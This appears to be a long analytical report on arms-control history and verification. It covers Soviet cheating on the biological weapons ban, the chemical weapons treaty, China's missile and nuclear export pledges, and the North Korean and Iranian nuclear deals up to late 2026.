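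The United States had encouraged this belief through a covert disinformation campaign in the late 1960s, which implied that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they also think Soviet officials increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same.

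Nixon's decision was a much larger unilateral step than most of those in Osgood's GRIT, and it still failed to reassure Moscow. Closing one weapons laboratory does not prove that there isn't another. Inspections might have helped by showing Soviet officials that the American programme had ended. But they might have made little difference if, as Zilinskas thinks, the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the truth and did not necessarily pass it on.

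The convention probably affected how Moscow ran the programme. Because the work was about to become illegal, the Soviet Union classified it more highly than its nuclear weapons. This secrecy made the weapons less useful for deterrence, since a government cannot openly threaten a rival with weapons it denies having. The secrecy also made it harder for other countries to prepare a defence.

### Why detection took 17 years

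Pasechnik defected 17 years after the signing, a much longer delay than any at which cooperation could last in the earlier model of repeated cooperation, given the values in its table. Satellites could photograph a factory but could not show whether it was making vaccines or weapons. Very few Soviet officials had clearance to know about the programme. Even an accident as large as Sverdlovsk could be explained innocently, and no outsider could demand to see Compound 19.

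The critics are therefore right that a state could cheat on this treaty for many years at little risk. Even when other governments strongly suspected the Soviet Union of cheating, it could block an investigation in the Security Council. In 1988 the UN endorsed a procedure for the Secretary-General to investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks, but it does not cover secret production.

### The chemical weapons treaty

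Governments eventually returned to chemical weapons, which Britain had set aside. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993, requires its parties to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection. It also set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites. Any party can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another country. The convention had 193 parties in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

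The parties declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed all of it under OPCW supervision. Russia finished destroying its share of about 40,000 tonnes in 2017, and the United States finished destroying its 28,000 or so in July 2023. Both missed the final deadline of 2012, mainly because destroying the weapons safely is slow and expensive.

Some parties still cheated. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out further attacks with sarin and chlorine. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denies. In the convention's first 25 years, no government requested a challenge inspection, even though several had accused others of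 violations.

Inspections have not prevented violations, but they have let other countries confirm the destruction of very large chemical arsenals. They would probably achieve less against biological weapons. A chemical arsenal can weigh thousands of tonnes, whereas a laboratory can destroy its bacteria before inspectors arrive and later grow a new stock from a small sample.

Separating biological from chemical weapons in the negotiations may have reduced the pressure for a chemical ban, which took almost 21 more years. But the joint talks had already stalled before Britain proposed the split, and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections only under Gorbachev. Insisting on a joint ban would probably have left biological weapons legal for most of those years.

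### Attempts to add inspections

The Soviet revelations and the chemical treaty encouraged governments to try to strengthen the biological one. Verification experts carried out a study from 1992 to 1994, and an Ad Hoc Group held negotiations from 1994 to 2001, according to CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons. The group drafted a protocol under which states would declare relevant laboratories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches.

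In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose its biodefence and commercial secrets. Moscow had refused inspectors for decades because transparency conflicted with security, and Washington now refused them partly for the same reason. The talks stopped that August, and later attempts to restart them, including one in 2011, also failed (Mathews, *Efforts to Strengthen the BTWC with a Legally Binding Protocol*, 2022). The change of president in 2009 made little difference, as the Obama administration avoided the subject in its own plan for the convention (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol*, 2009).

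Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a conference of the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Dando and Whitby (2024) quote the conference's president as saying that no issue would be "off the table", including legally binding measures. The group's mandate covers seven subjects, from verification to help for countries under attack.

At its August 2026 session, the group moved closer to agreement on a system for reviewing new science but remained divided over how far states may restrict exports of biological materials and technology. It then had five negotiating days left to finish its report for a review conference in 2027 (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026). In November 2026, the convention had 189 parties and still had no independent body to inspect them (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A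 Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026).

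## How China came to restrict its missile and nuclear exports

In the 1980s China sold missiles and nuclear technology to countries that most other suppliers avoided, and it belonged to none of the groups that tried to restrict this trade. Between 1992 and 2004 it accepted restraints one at a time, usually while the United States was threatening sanctions or offering trade, but it never accepted all the rules Washington wanted.

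China began these exports mainly to earn money. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) cites a 1983 American intelligence estimate on their origins. According to the estimate, Chinese leaders realised in 1979 that they couldn't afford their modernisation plans and told ministries to sell surplus goods abroad. From 1981 the exports included nuclear materials without safeguards, the inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons. China also sold missiles to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran.

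China gave Pakistan the most dangerous help. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who once headed Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, said that in 1982 China supplied 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs, along with a bomb design and 15 tons of the uranium gas that centrifuges enrich. In return, China got centrifuge technology that Khan had acquired in Europe. Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a history for Congress, notes that Khan reportedly sold the Chinese design to Libya.

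Washington wanted China to follow two sets of export rules that other supplier countries had written without Chinese involvement. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), adopted in 1987, is a set of voluntary guidelines that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and of the parts to make them. According to Speier's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995), the United States began seeking agreement on it among the seven leading industrial democracies in late 1982. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) agree to sell reactors and nuclear fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to states that accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear facilities.

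### Satellite launches and the missile pledges of 1992 and 1994

From 1988 the United States allowed Chinese rockets to launch American satellites. Each satellite needed an export licence and, after China crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, a presidential waiver as well. The launches earned foreign currency for China Great Wall Industry Corporation, a state-owned company. The industry it belonged to also built missiles, so Washington could threaten the industry's space business to influence its missile sales.

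In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on Great Wall and another state-owned exporter for supplying missile technology to Pakistan. China tentatively promised that November, and again in February 1992, to abide by the MTCR guidelines. The United States waived the sanctions in March, the same month China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China left talks on arms control in the Middle East, and in November it delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan. Kan thinks China had probably planned the delivery before the fighter sale, although it looked like retaliation.

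The M-11 was close to the MTCR limit. Its range is usually published as about 280 kilometres with an 800-kilogram load, but it could fly more than 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram load. China could claim that the missile as sold was permitted, while the United States held that the test was the missile's inherent capability.

In August 1993 the United States imposed new sanctions on China's aerospace ministry and its companies. The sanctions were for transferring missile technology, because Washington had not yet formally concluded that Pakistan had complete missiles. In October 1994 China reaffirmed its promise in a joint statement that adopted the American test of inherent capability, and Washington waived the sanctions four weeks later. Washington made no formal finding about complete M-11s until 2000. American law set heavier penalties for selling whole missiles than for selling parts,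 which gave officials who wanted good relations with Beijing a reason to delay that finding.

### Ring magnets, Iran and the nuclear pledges of 1996 and 1997

In 1995 a Chinese state-owned company sold about 5,000 ring magnets to Khan's laboratory. These magnets support the fast-spinning rotors of the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The sale was worth only about $70,000, but American law allowed the government to punish it by cutting off government loans for exports to China, and the government suspended new loans while it considered what to do. On 11 May 1996 China promised not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked safeguards. The United States decided against sanctions, saying it did not have enough evidence to justify them.

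American intelligence still called China the "principal supplier" of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the second half of 1996. That period began only seven weeks after the pledge, so some deliveries may have been made under older contracts.

Washington also wanted China to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran. In 1991 China had sent Iran 1.8 tons of natural uranium, a shipment the IAEA discovered only in 2003. China had also agreed to build a plant that would turn uranium ore into the gas used for enrichment. China and Iran both described this work as civilian.

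The United States offered civil nuclear trade as an inducement. The two countries had signed an agreement in 1985 that would let American companies sell reactors to China, but Congress required the president to certify China's record on nuclear exports first, and no president did so for 12 years. Before a summit in Washington in October 1997, China issued regulations that allowed nuclear exports only to facilities under IAEA safeguards. It also joined the Zangger Committee, an older group of nuclear suppliers with looser rules, and promised not to begin any new nuclear cooperation with Iran. President Clinton signed the certifications in January 1998. The American company Westinghouse won a contract for four reactors in December 2006.

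China cancelled the uranium plant, but Iran had the designs and finished the plant itself. American intelligence agencies at first judged that the pledge on Iran appeared to be holding, but they dropped this judgement from their reports in February 2001. Two years later the director of the CIA, George Tenet, told Congress that Chinese firms "may be backing away" from the pledge. Washington never established how much the Chinese government knew about what the firms were doing.

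The agreement on civil trade had an advantage over a one-off payment because the United States could stop the trade later. Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, told Congress in 1998 that China would know breaking its commitments would jeopardise future cooperation. But the threat became harder to carry out once an American company had billions of dollars at stake, and in 2015 the two governments renewed the agreement despite continuing complaints about Chinese exports.

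### The missile pledge of 2000 and the rules of 2002

Clinton's advisers considered a larger bargain on missiles before a second summit, held in Beijing in June 1998. According to a leaked memo, they proposed to allow more satellite launches, permanently waive the Tiananmen sanctions on launches and support Chinese membership of the MTCR. In return, China would have to control its missile exports effectively. China said only that it was "actively studying" membership. It reportedly asked the United States to promise not to sell missile defences to Taiwan, in exchange for an end to Chinese missile sales to Iran, but the two sides reached no agreement.

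In February 2000 the United States suspended licences for satellite exports. That November China said it had no intention of helping any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and it promised to publish export controls "as soon as possible". The pledge covered help with building missiles as well as sales of finished ones. On the same day Washington waived the sanctions due for the M-11 missiles and agreed to resume processing satellite licences.

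Within months a Chinese company, China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation, had reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of components for its Shaheen missiles. In February 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, said China should stop carrying out contracts signed before the pledge, which suggests that China thought it could still do so. By then the United States had imposed two-year sanctions on the company. The Helms Amendment, a provision of US law, extends such penalties to all Chinese government activity in missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft, so the sanctions also stopped satellite exports to China.

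China published its missile export regulations on 25 August 2002, two months before its president, Jiang Zemin, visited President George W. Bush in Texas. The list of controlled goods closely followed the MTCR's, but the regulations lacked the MTCR guidelines' strong presumption against exporting complete long-range missiles. Bush kept the sanctions in place because he had doubts about enforcement.

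Satellite licences had lost much of their value as a bargaining tool by this time. The last presidential waiver for a satellite export to China dates from 1998, and when Congress relaxed the rules for other countries in the defence act for 2013, it kept the ban on China. China has little reason to change its exports to lift a ban it expects to be permanent.

### Two applications in 2004

China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in January 2004, and the group admitted it on 28 May with American support. Three weeks before the decision, China signed a contract to build Pakistan a second reactor at Chashma. The group's rules would normally have forbidden the sale because Pakistan does not let inspectors into all its nuclear facilities, but they exempt contracts signed before the supplier joins. John Wolf, an assistant secretary of state, acknowledged to Congress that the administration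 had not seen the contract. He argued that membership would expose China's export policy to pressure from many countries.

Membership did not stop the reactor sales. China has since worked on a third, fourth and fifth reactor at Chashma, and the United States considers only the site's first two reactors consistent with China's commitments. Beijing has argued that the third and fourth were covered by an agreement it made with Pakistan in 2003. The reactors are under IAEA safeguards and contribute much less to Pakistan's weapons than the uranium and bomb design of 1982. But the sales weaken the rule that a state must open all its facilities to inspection before it can buy a reactor.

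The MTCR did not accept China's application. Critics in Washington feared that membership would exempt China from some American sanctions, give it access to intelligence and let it obstruct the group's decisions. The United States had also sanctioned Norinco, a large state-owned arms maker, several times in 2003 over missile technology. China still follows the missile guidelines without being a member. The refusal kept membership available as a reward but left China with no say in rules that Washington expects it to enforce.

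### Three explanations for the change

Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a rising power into global nonproliferation regimes*, argues that American rewards and penalties played a large and lasting part in China's export restrictions. His later book, *Reluctant Restraint*, reaches a similar conclusion, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary. The timing supports him, since China made its missile pledges of 1992, 1994 and 2000 in return for waived sanctions and issued the regulations of 1997 and 2002 within two months of a summit.

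But the United States waived sanctions three times for much the same promise, though the wording became clearer each time. Medeiros finds that many in China came to see some of the pledges as political commitments that depended on relations with the United States. This was a drawback of using linkage to obtain them. In 2002 an unnamed Chinese official complained that the United States accused China of breaking its commitments while itself selling arms to Taiwan, which he called "also a kind of proliferation". American plans for missile defence also made China less willing to support export controls.

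Another explanation is that China wanted to repair its international reputation after 1989. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, find some of the best evidence for this in China's decision to stop nuclear tests, a decision in which American licences mattered much less. By early 1996 China was the only country still testing. Japan had suspended grants in protest, three Central Asian governments had complained about the tests near their borders, and most developing countries supported a ban. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September, despite its weapons scientists' deep reservations.

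China's concern for its reputation would also help to explain why, in Medeiros's account, the United States had much more success in limiting Chinese nuclear exports than missile exports. Nearly every country had joined or was joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a supplier that ignored it stood out. The missile guidelines came from a small group of mostly Western governments, and no treaty bans the sale of missiles. China's original motive had also weakened by the 2000s, because missile sales were worth very little compared with the rest of its exports.

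Chinese officials and experts may have changed the policy from inside. China's Foreign Ministry set up a department for arms control in 1997, and a community of specialists grew up around the negotiations. They understood the rules, and their careers depended on China taking part in arms control. Many of them arrived too late to have influenced the first pledges, but their influence could explain why China turned later promises into detailed regulations. It is harder to show how often they won arguments with the companies that wanted to export.

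Relations with the United States have deteriorated badly since the late 2010s, which provides a rough test of these explanations. If China had restricted its exports only to win American favours, it would have had good reason to resume selling complete missiles. Official American reports do not show that it has. China may have come to value the restraint for its own sake, or it may have had no buyer worth the trouble.

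### Whether the promises were hollow

Critics of American policy argue that China made vague promises and enforced them weakly, and the record supports the first charge. In 1996 the State Department said in a fact sheet that China had committed to both the MTCR's guidelines and its annex, the list of controlled parts and materials. Four years later a Senate committee reported that the department had told Congress China accepted the guidelines but not the annex. If so, China had promised little about components.

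China's exports are also difficult to check. No international inspectors examine its shipments, and American intelligence can be wrong. In 1993 American officials suspected that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but a search found none. China resented the search for years, and it has not joined the American-led Proliferation Security Initiative for stopping suspicious cargoes.

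Separating complete weapons from components makes it easier to judge whether the pledges changed anything. The table compares sales from the 1980s and 1990s with recent findings, drawing on Kan and the Congressional Research Service.

| Type of export | 1980s and 1990s | Recent findings |
|---|---|---|
| Complete long-range missiles | China sold them to Saudi Arabia and Pakistan | Official US reports indicate that these transfers have ended |
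| Missile parts and materials | State-owned firms supplied Pakistan and Iran | Chinese companies still supply both countries |
| Help for nuclear weapons | China gave Pakistan uranium and a bomb design | Direct government involvement has ended, but the United States listed a company in 2025 for aiding Pakistan's uninspected nuclear work |
| Civil reactors for Pakistan | Work began on one reactor at Chashma | Five reactors at Chashma |

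China's government stopped selling complete missiles and nuclear weapons technology, which is a substantial change and the main evidence that its promises had some substance. But it stopped after Pakistan had received much of what it needed, and trade shifted from complete missiles to parts. According to American intelligence, by late 2003 Chinese companies were helping Pakistan move towards mass production of short-range missiles and develop longer-range ones. This may be worse than selling finished missiles, because a country with its own factory can keep making more.

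The sellers have also changed. *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, finds that the government and state-owned firms were the main source of this technology two decades earlier, and that Chinese companies have since taken over that role. This distinction can mislead, because American reports often refer only to Chinese "entities", which may be state-owned. Tenet told senators in 2002 that firms sometimes acted on their own but that the government condoned some of their activities.

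Sanctions seem to have worked better on large firms than on small traders. Kan's list shows seven rounds of sanctions on Norinco between 2003 and 2005 and none from then through 2014. Norinco did business around the world, so it had a lot to lose from American penalties. By 2006 sanctioned companies were seeking American training in export controls, and in 2008 Norinco's president signed a commitment to follow them. The same year Washington lifted its sanctions on Great Wall. But in 2011 Norinco was one of three companies that tried to sell conventional arms to Libya despite a UN embargo, and another state-owned exporter, China Precision Machinery, faced new sanctions in 2013.

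Li Fangwei, a businessman also known as Karl Lee, had much less to lose. The United States sanctioned him or his companies 14 times between 2004 and 2014 for supplying Iran's missile programme. He worked through a series of front companies. In 2014 the United States offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest. Foreign reporters had managed to contact him, but China had not arrested him.

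In the 1990s China could plausibly claim that it lacked the officials and laws to control thousands of exporters, but that excuse is weaker now. In 2013 it published a list of about 900 items that companies could no longer export to North Korea, so it can draw up strict controls when it wants to. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that China had not devoted the necessary effort to stopping the sales, and that after 20 years "it becomes a choice".

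### Exports to Iran in 2025 and 2026

American complaints still centre on exports to Iran. In April 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned five companies based in China over a network that bought ingredients for missile propellant. The State Department reported in April 2026 that entities in China were Iran's primary source for a range of equipment and technology used in its ballistic missile programme. By then Iran was at war with the United States and Israel, so the exports could help it replace missiles it was losing or firing.

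The United States announced further sanctions in May 2026, days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi in Beijing. The Standard's *US imposes sanctions on companies it accuses of aiding Iran's weapons sector* lists a company in the Chinese port of Ningbo accused of supplying materials for ballistic missiles. In September the United States sanctioned a representative of Iran's defence ministry in Beijing for arranging purchases of components and finished weapons in China, according to *Treasury Sanctions 10 Targets Over Iran Weapons Procurement Under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026).

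China's missile pledges do not cover all finished weapons, so a deal for such weapons may not be a return to the trade of the 1980s. i24NEWS's *US Treasury sanctions nine over Iran weapons procurement networks* reports that an Iranian organisation tried to buy portable anti-aircraft missiles from China, but these have a range of a few kilometres, far below the MTCR limit. The materials for ballistic missiles are a more serious problem, because China promised in 2000 not to help other countries build ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons.

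American officials raised a number of missile-related cases with Beijing in 2022, and a State Department report later listed most of them as unresolved. The 2024 and 2025 editions of that report do not discuss Chinese missile transfers, but this does not show that the sales stopped. The department found in another report that Chinese firms supplied missile programmes in Iran, North Korea and Pakistan in both 2023 and 2024.

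## Nuclear limits in exchange for benefits: North Korea and Iran

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two nuclear power reactors. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Both governments had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to build nuclear weapons, and both refused to give up entirely the technology for making bomb material. The United States and its partners offered benefits rather than limits on anything the United States owned, which exposed them to the charge of rewarding a state for keeping a promise it had already made.

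### The freeze of 1994

Used reactor fuel contains plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate for a bomb. By 1992 North Korea had a reprocessing plant and a 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon, and it was building two more reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts. IAEA inspectors who arrived that year found that their measurements did not match North Korea's account of its plutonium. In March 1993 North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon.

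The two countries ended the crisis with the *Agreed Framework Between the United States of America and the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1994). North Korea had a month to stop the small reactor, the reprocessing plant and all work on the larger reactors, with IAEA inspectors monitoring. It also agreed not to reprocess the fuel it had already used. Alvarez (2020), who helped organise the work, describes securing about 8,000 highly radioactive fuel rods. The rods contained an estimated 20 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, according to *North Korea's Choice* (Hecker, Lee and Braun, 2010).

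In return, the United States promised to arrange for two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003. Together they would have a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. Until the first reactor was running, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. Both sides also promised to reduce barriers to trade and move towards full diplomatic relations.

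Under the 1994 agreement, North Korea had to freeze its programme first, but it did not have to account for the plutonium it had already produced until much of the reactor project was complete. The CIA thought the unaccounted-for plutonium was enough for one or two weapons. The negotiators left the most intrusive inspections until near the end, whereas Baruch had wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the start.

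### Late oil and unfinished reactors

The United States, Japan and South Korea set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to supply the oil and build the reactors. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin 2005) lists contributions up to 2004 of about $1.36 billion from South Korea, $481 million from Japan, $405 million from the United States and $121 million from the European Union.

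KEDO was often short of money. At a 1998 hearing, a U.S. senator said that it had delivered 152,000 of that year's 500,000 tons of oil and owed $47 million from previous years (*Senate Hearing 105-652*). Deliveries then improved. By the end of July 1999, North Korea had received 1.9 million of the roughly 2 million tons implied by the original schedule, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. American officials thought North Korea had diverted perhaps 5 per cent of the oil.

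The reactors fell much further behind. Republicans won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and many of them opposed the agreement. From 1998 Congress required the president to certify progress in nuclear and missile talks before it released money for KEDO. North Korea added to the delay by firing a long-range missile over Japan in August 1998. KEDO poured concrete for the first reactor in August 2002, and the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* says the reactor was unlikely to operate before 2008.

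### The enrichment dispute and the first test

A state can also make a bomb from highly enriched uranium, which does not require a reactor. Hecker and colleagues say that North Korea restarted work on enrichment in the late 1990s, reportedly with centrifuge technology from Khan, the Pakistani scientist. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment directly, but it required North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. The enrichment work went against that commitment, but no inspectors were checking for it. North Korea's work toward a bomb was displaced from a route that the IAEA was monitoring to one that it was not.

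George W. Bush's administration, which took office in 2001, disliked the agreement. In 2002 American intelligence concluded that North Korea was pursuing a centrifuge programme. American officials raised the matter that October and reported that the North Koreans had admitted it, though North Korea at first denied this. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later wrote that the intelligence was "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework".

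KEDO suspended the oil shipments in November. North Korea then announced that it would restart its reactor, expelled the inspectors and declared in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also reprocessed the stored fuel. In September 2005 it signed a joint statement on removing nuclear weapons from the Korean peninsula, but the United States imposed financial sanctions at about the same time. North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, with only partial success. By then KEDO had cancelled the reactors.

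Hecker and colleagues call the American decision to confront North Korea in 2002 "disastrous". They argue that it traded the risk of a uranium bomb many years away for a plutonium bomb that took only months. In summer 2010 they wrote that there was no convincing evidence of North Korean enrichment beyond an exploratory stage. That November, North Korea showed Hecker a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. North Korea may have built most of the plant after the agreement collapsed, so the visit did not settle how far enrichment had progressed by 2002.

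### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

The Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* estimates that the small reactor could produce 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, the 50-megawatt reactor 56 kilograms and the 200-megawatt reactor 220 kilograms. Hecker and colleagues estimate roughly 300 kilograms a year for the two larger reactors combined. The freeze lasted about eight years, and nobody knows when North Korea would have finished the larger reactors without it. The table assumes that the 50-megawatt reactor would have started at the end of 1998 and the 200-megawatt reactor at the end of 2000, and that each bomb would need 5 kilograms of plutonium.

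| Reactors operating without the freeze | Plutonium produced by the end of 2002 | Bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Small reactor only | 48 kg | About 10 |
| Small reactor and 50-megawatt reactor | 272 kg | About 54 |
| All three | 712 kg | About 142 |

The last row is probably too high, because the existing reprocessing plant could handle only the fuel from the two smaller reactors. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, concluded in 2003 that North Korea could have had as many as 100 weapons by then without the agreement. His estimate falls between the second and third rows.

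The freeze prevented a large plutonium arsenal, mainly by halting work on two unfinished reactors, which had decayed beyond repair by 2010. Hecker and colleagues estimated that North Korea then had only 24 to 42 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four to eight bombs. But the freeze only delayed a small arsenal, because the agreement left the used fuel in the country. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Beyond the Agreed Framework* warned that North Korea could start extracting about five bombs' worth of plutonium within weeks of reopening its reprocessing plant.

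### The limits on Iran's enrichment

Iran reached its agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It took effect in January 2016.

Only about 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Centrifuges raise this proportion by removing the other 993 atoms, nearly all uranium-238. If no uranium-235 were lost, they would need to remove about 809 of these atoms to reach 3.67 per cent, the limit in the deal, 988 to reach 60 per cent and 992 to reach the 90 per cent usual for weapons. Most of the work is therefore done long before uranium reaches weapons grade.

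| | 2013, before the main limits | Limit under the deal | June 2025, before the strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 20 per cent | 3.67 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Stock of enriched uranium | Several tonnes | About 200 kg | About 9 tonnes |
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | About 6,100, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | Roughly 20,000, most of them faster models |
| Estimated time to make material for one bomb | 2 to 3 months | About a year | A week or two |

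The times are American government estimates and exclude the work of turning the material into a weapon. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's entire permitted stockpile contained about 7 kilograms of uranium-235. The centrifuge limits lasted for 10 years and the caps on enrichment and stockpile for 15. Iran also had to disable a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium.

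Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily. They could also monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mining for 25. If they suspected secret work at another site, Iran could delay their access for up to 24 days. Critics said this gave Iran time to remove evidence. Supporters replied that traces of uranium are very hard to clean up. The delay could still have helped Iran hide work that used no nuclear material.

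In return, the other governments lifted their nuclear sanctions, which allowed Iran to sell more oil and use money frozen abroad. If Iran broke the deal, any of them could start a process known as snapback, which would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and let the sanctions return, so Russia or China could not use its own veto to protect Iran. Baruch had asked the Soviet Union to give up its veto over penalties. The drafters of 2015 got a similar result by having the Council vote on whether to keep sanctions lifted instead of whether to impose them.

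### Compliance, withdrawal and escalation

Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia before the deal took effect. In its regular reports, the IAEA found that Iran was within the main limits, although in 2016 Iran twice slightly exceeded the cap on heavy water, which some reactors use. The day after the United States withdrew in May 2018, the agency's director general said that Iran was still carrying out its nuclear commitments.

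These findings covered what inspectors could see and did not show that Iran had been honest about its past. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). In 2018 Israeli agents stole records of that programme, and inspectors later found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared.

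President Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, arguing that the limits expired too soon and covered too little. Iran kept to the limits for about a year while European governments tried to preserve some trade. In July 2019 it exceeded the caps on stockpile and enrichment, and that November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant. Enrichment reached 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April. Iran also restricted inspections. A Pentagon official told Congress in 2023 that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days.

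### Sanctions, strikes and war in 2025 and 2026

The United States and Iran began new talks in April 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. The United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the agency considers enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further.

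Britain, France and Germany started the snapback process in August 2025, less than two months before the right to use it expired, and UN sanctions returned in September. The United States had tried to use snapback in 2020, but most members of the Security Council said it had lost that right by leaving the deal.

Another round of talks ended in Geneva on 26 February 2026 without an agreement. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The two sides reached a ceasefire in April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions. They missed the 17 August deadline, as Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports.

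In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but still could not enter the bombed sites. By November the agency could not say where the 440.9 kilograms were, or another 8,599.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in October that the agency had seen no work to repair the damaged plants since June 2025. He has asked Iran to restore inspections through "gradual measures", a small case of staged engagement.

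Iran says it won't admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war is over. A deputy foreign minister claimed that the IAEA probably wanted to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Military action had followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, so Iran had some reason to fear that inspections could help its enemies. The United States gave it more reason by offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. The strikes destroyed equipment that the deal had only limited, but they left inspectors unable to find the uranium.

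The two sides did not seem close to an agreement in early December. In November, Trump had called Iran's terms unacceptable, and an Iranian clerical body, the Assembly of Experts, had urged the country's leaders to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to The Insider, a Russian news site.

### Whether the deals rewarded defiance

The objection that such deals reward defiance has some force in both cases. North Korea was promised two reactors after it threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea, which had given up its own nuclear weapons ambitions under American pressure in the 1970s, paid most of the cost of the North's reactors. Manyin records the criticism that aid encouraged "military blackmail". Iran had ignored Security Council demands since 2006 to stop enriching uranium, and the 2015 deal let it continue on a smaller scale. The US treasury secretary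 estimated that under the deal Iran could use a little over $50 billion of its frozen money.

Critics also thought the two light-water reactors promised to North Korea were themselves dangerous. *The Denuclearization of North Korea* (2002) argued that such reactors also produce material for bombs and could not run safely on the country's decrepit power grid. In *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*, Albright and Higgins (2000) quoted a congressional committee's claim that the reactors could supply material for 65 bombs a year. They replied that the existing reprocessing plant would need extensive changes to handle the new fuel, and that a secret plant large enough to process it would be hard to hide. North Korea never received either reactor.

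North Korea did receive the oil, and it used some of the time under the agreement to work on enrichment. But it made no new plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, and without the agreement it could have pursued both routes to a bomb at once. The delay was therefore more valuable to the United States than the critics acknowledged, although the United States did not use it to get the stored fuel out of North Korea.

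Iran's programme grew fastest when there was no agreement. It had 164 centrifuges running in one linked group in 2006 and about 19,000 installed by 2013, despite growing sanctions. It produced all its uranium enriched to 60 per cent after the United States left the deal. Critics could reply that Iran would have expanded anyway once the limits expired, and with a stronger economy because of the deal. The deal did not last long enough to test this.

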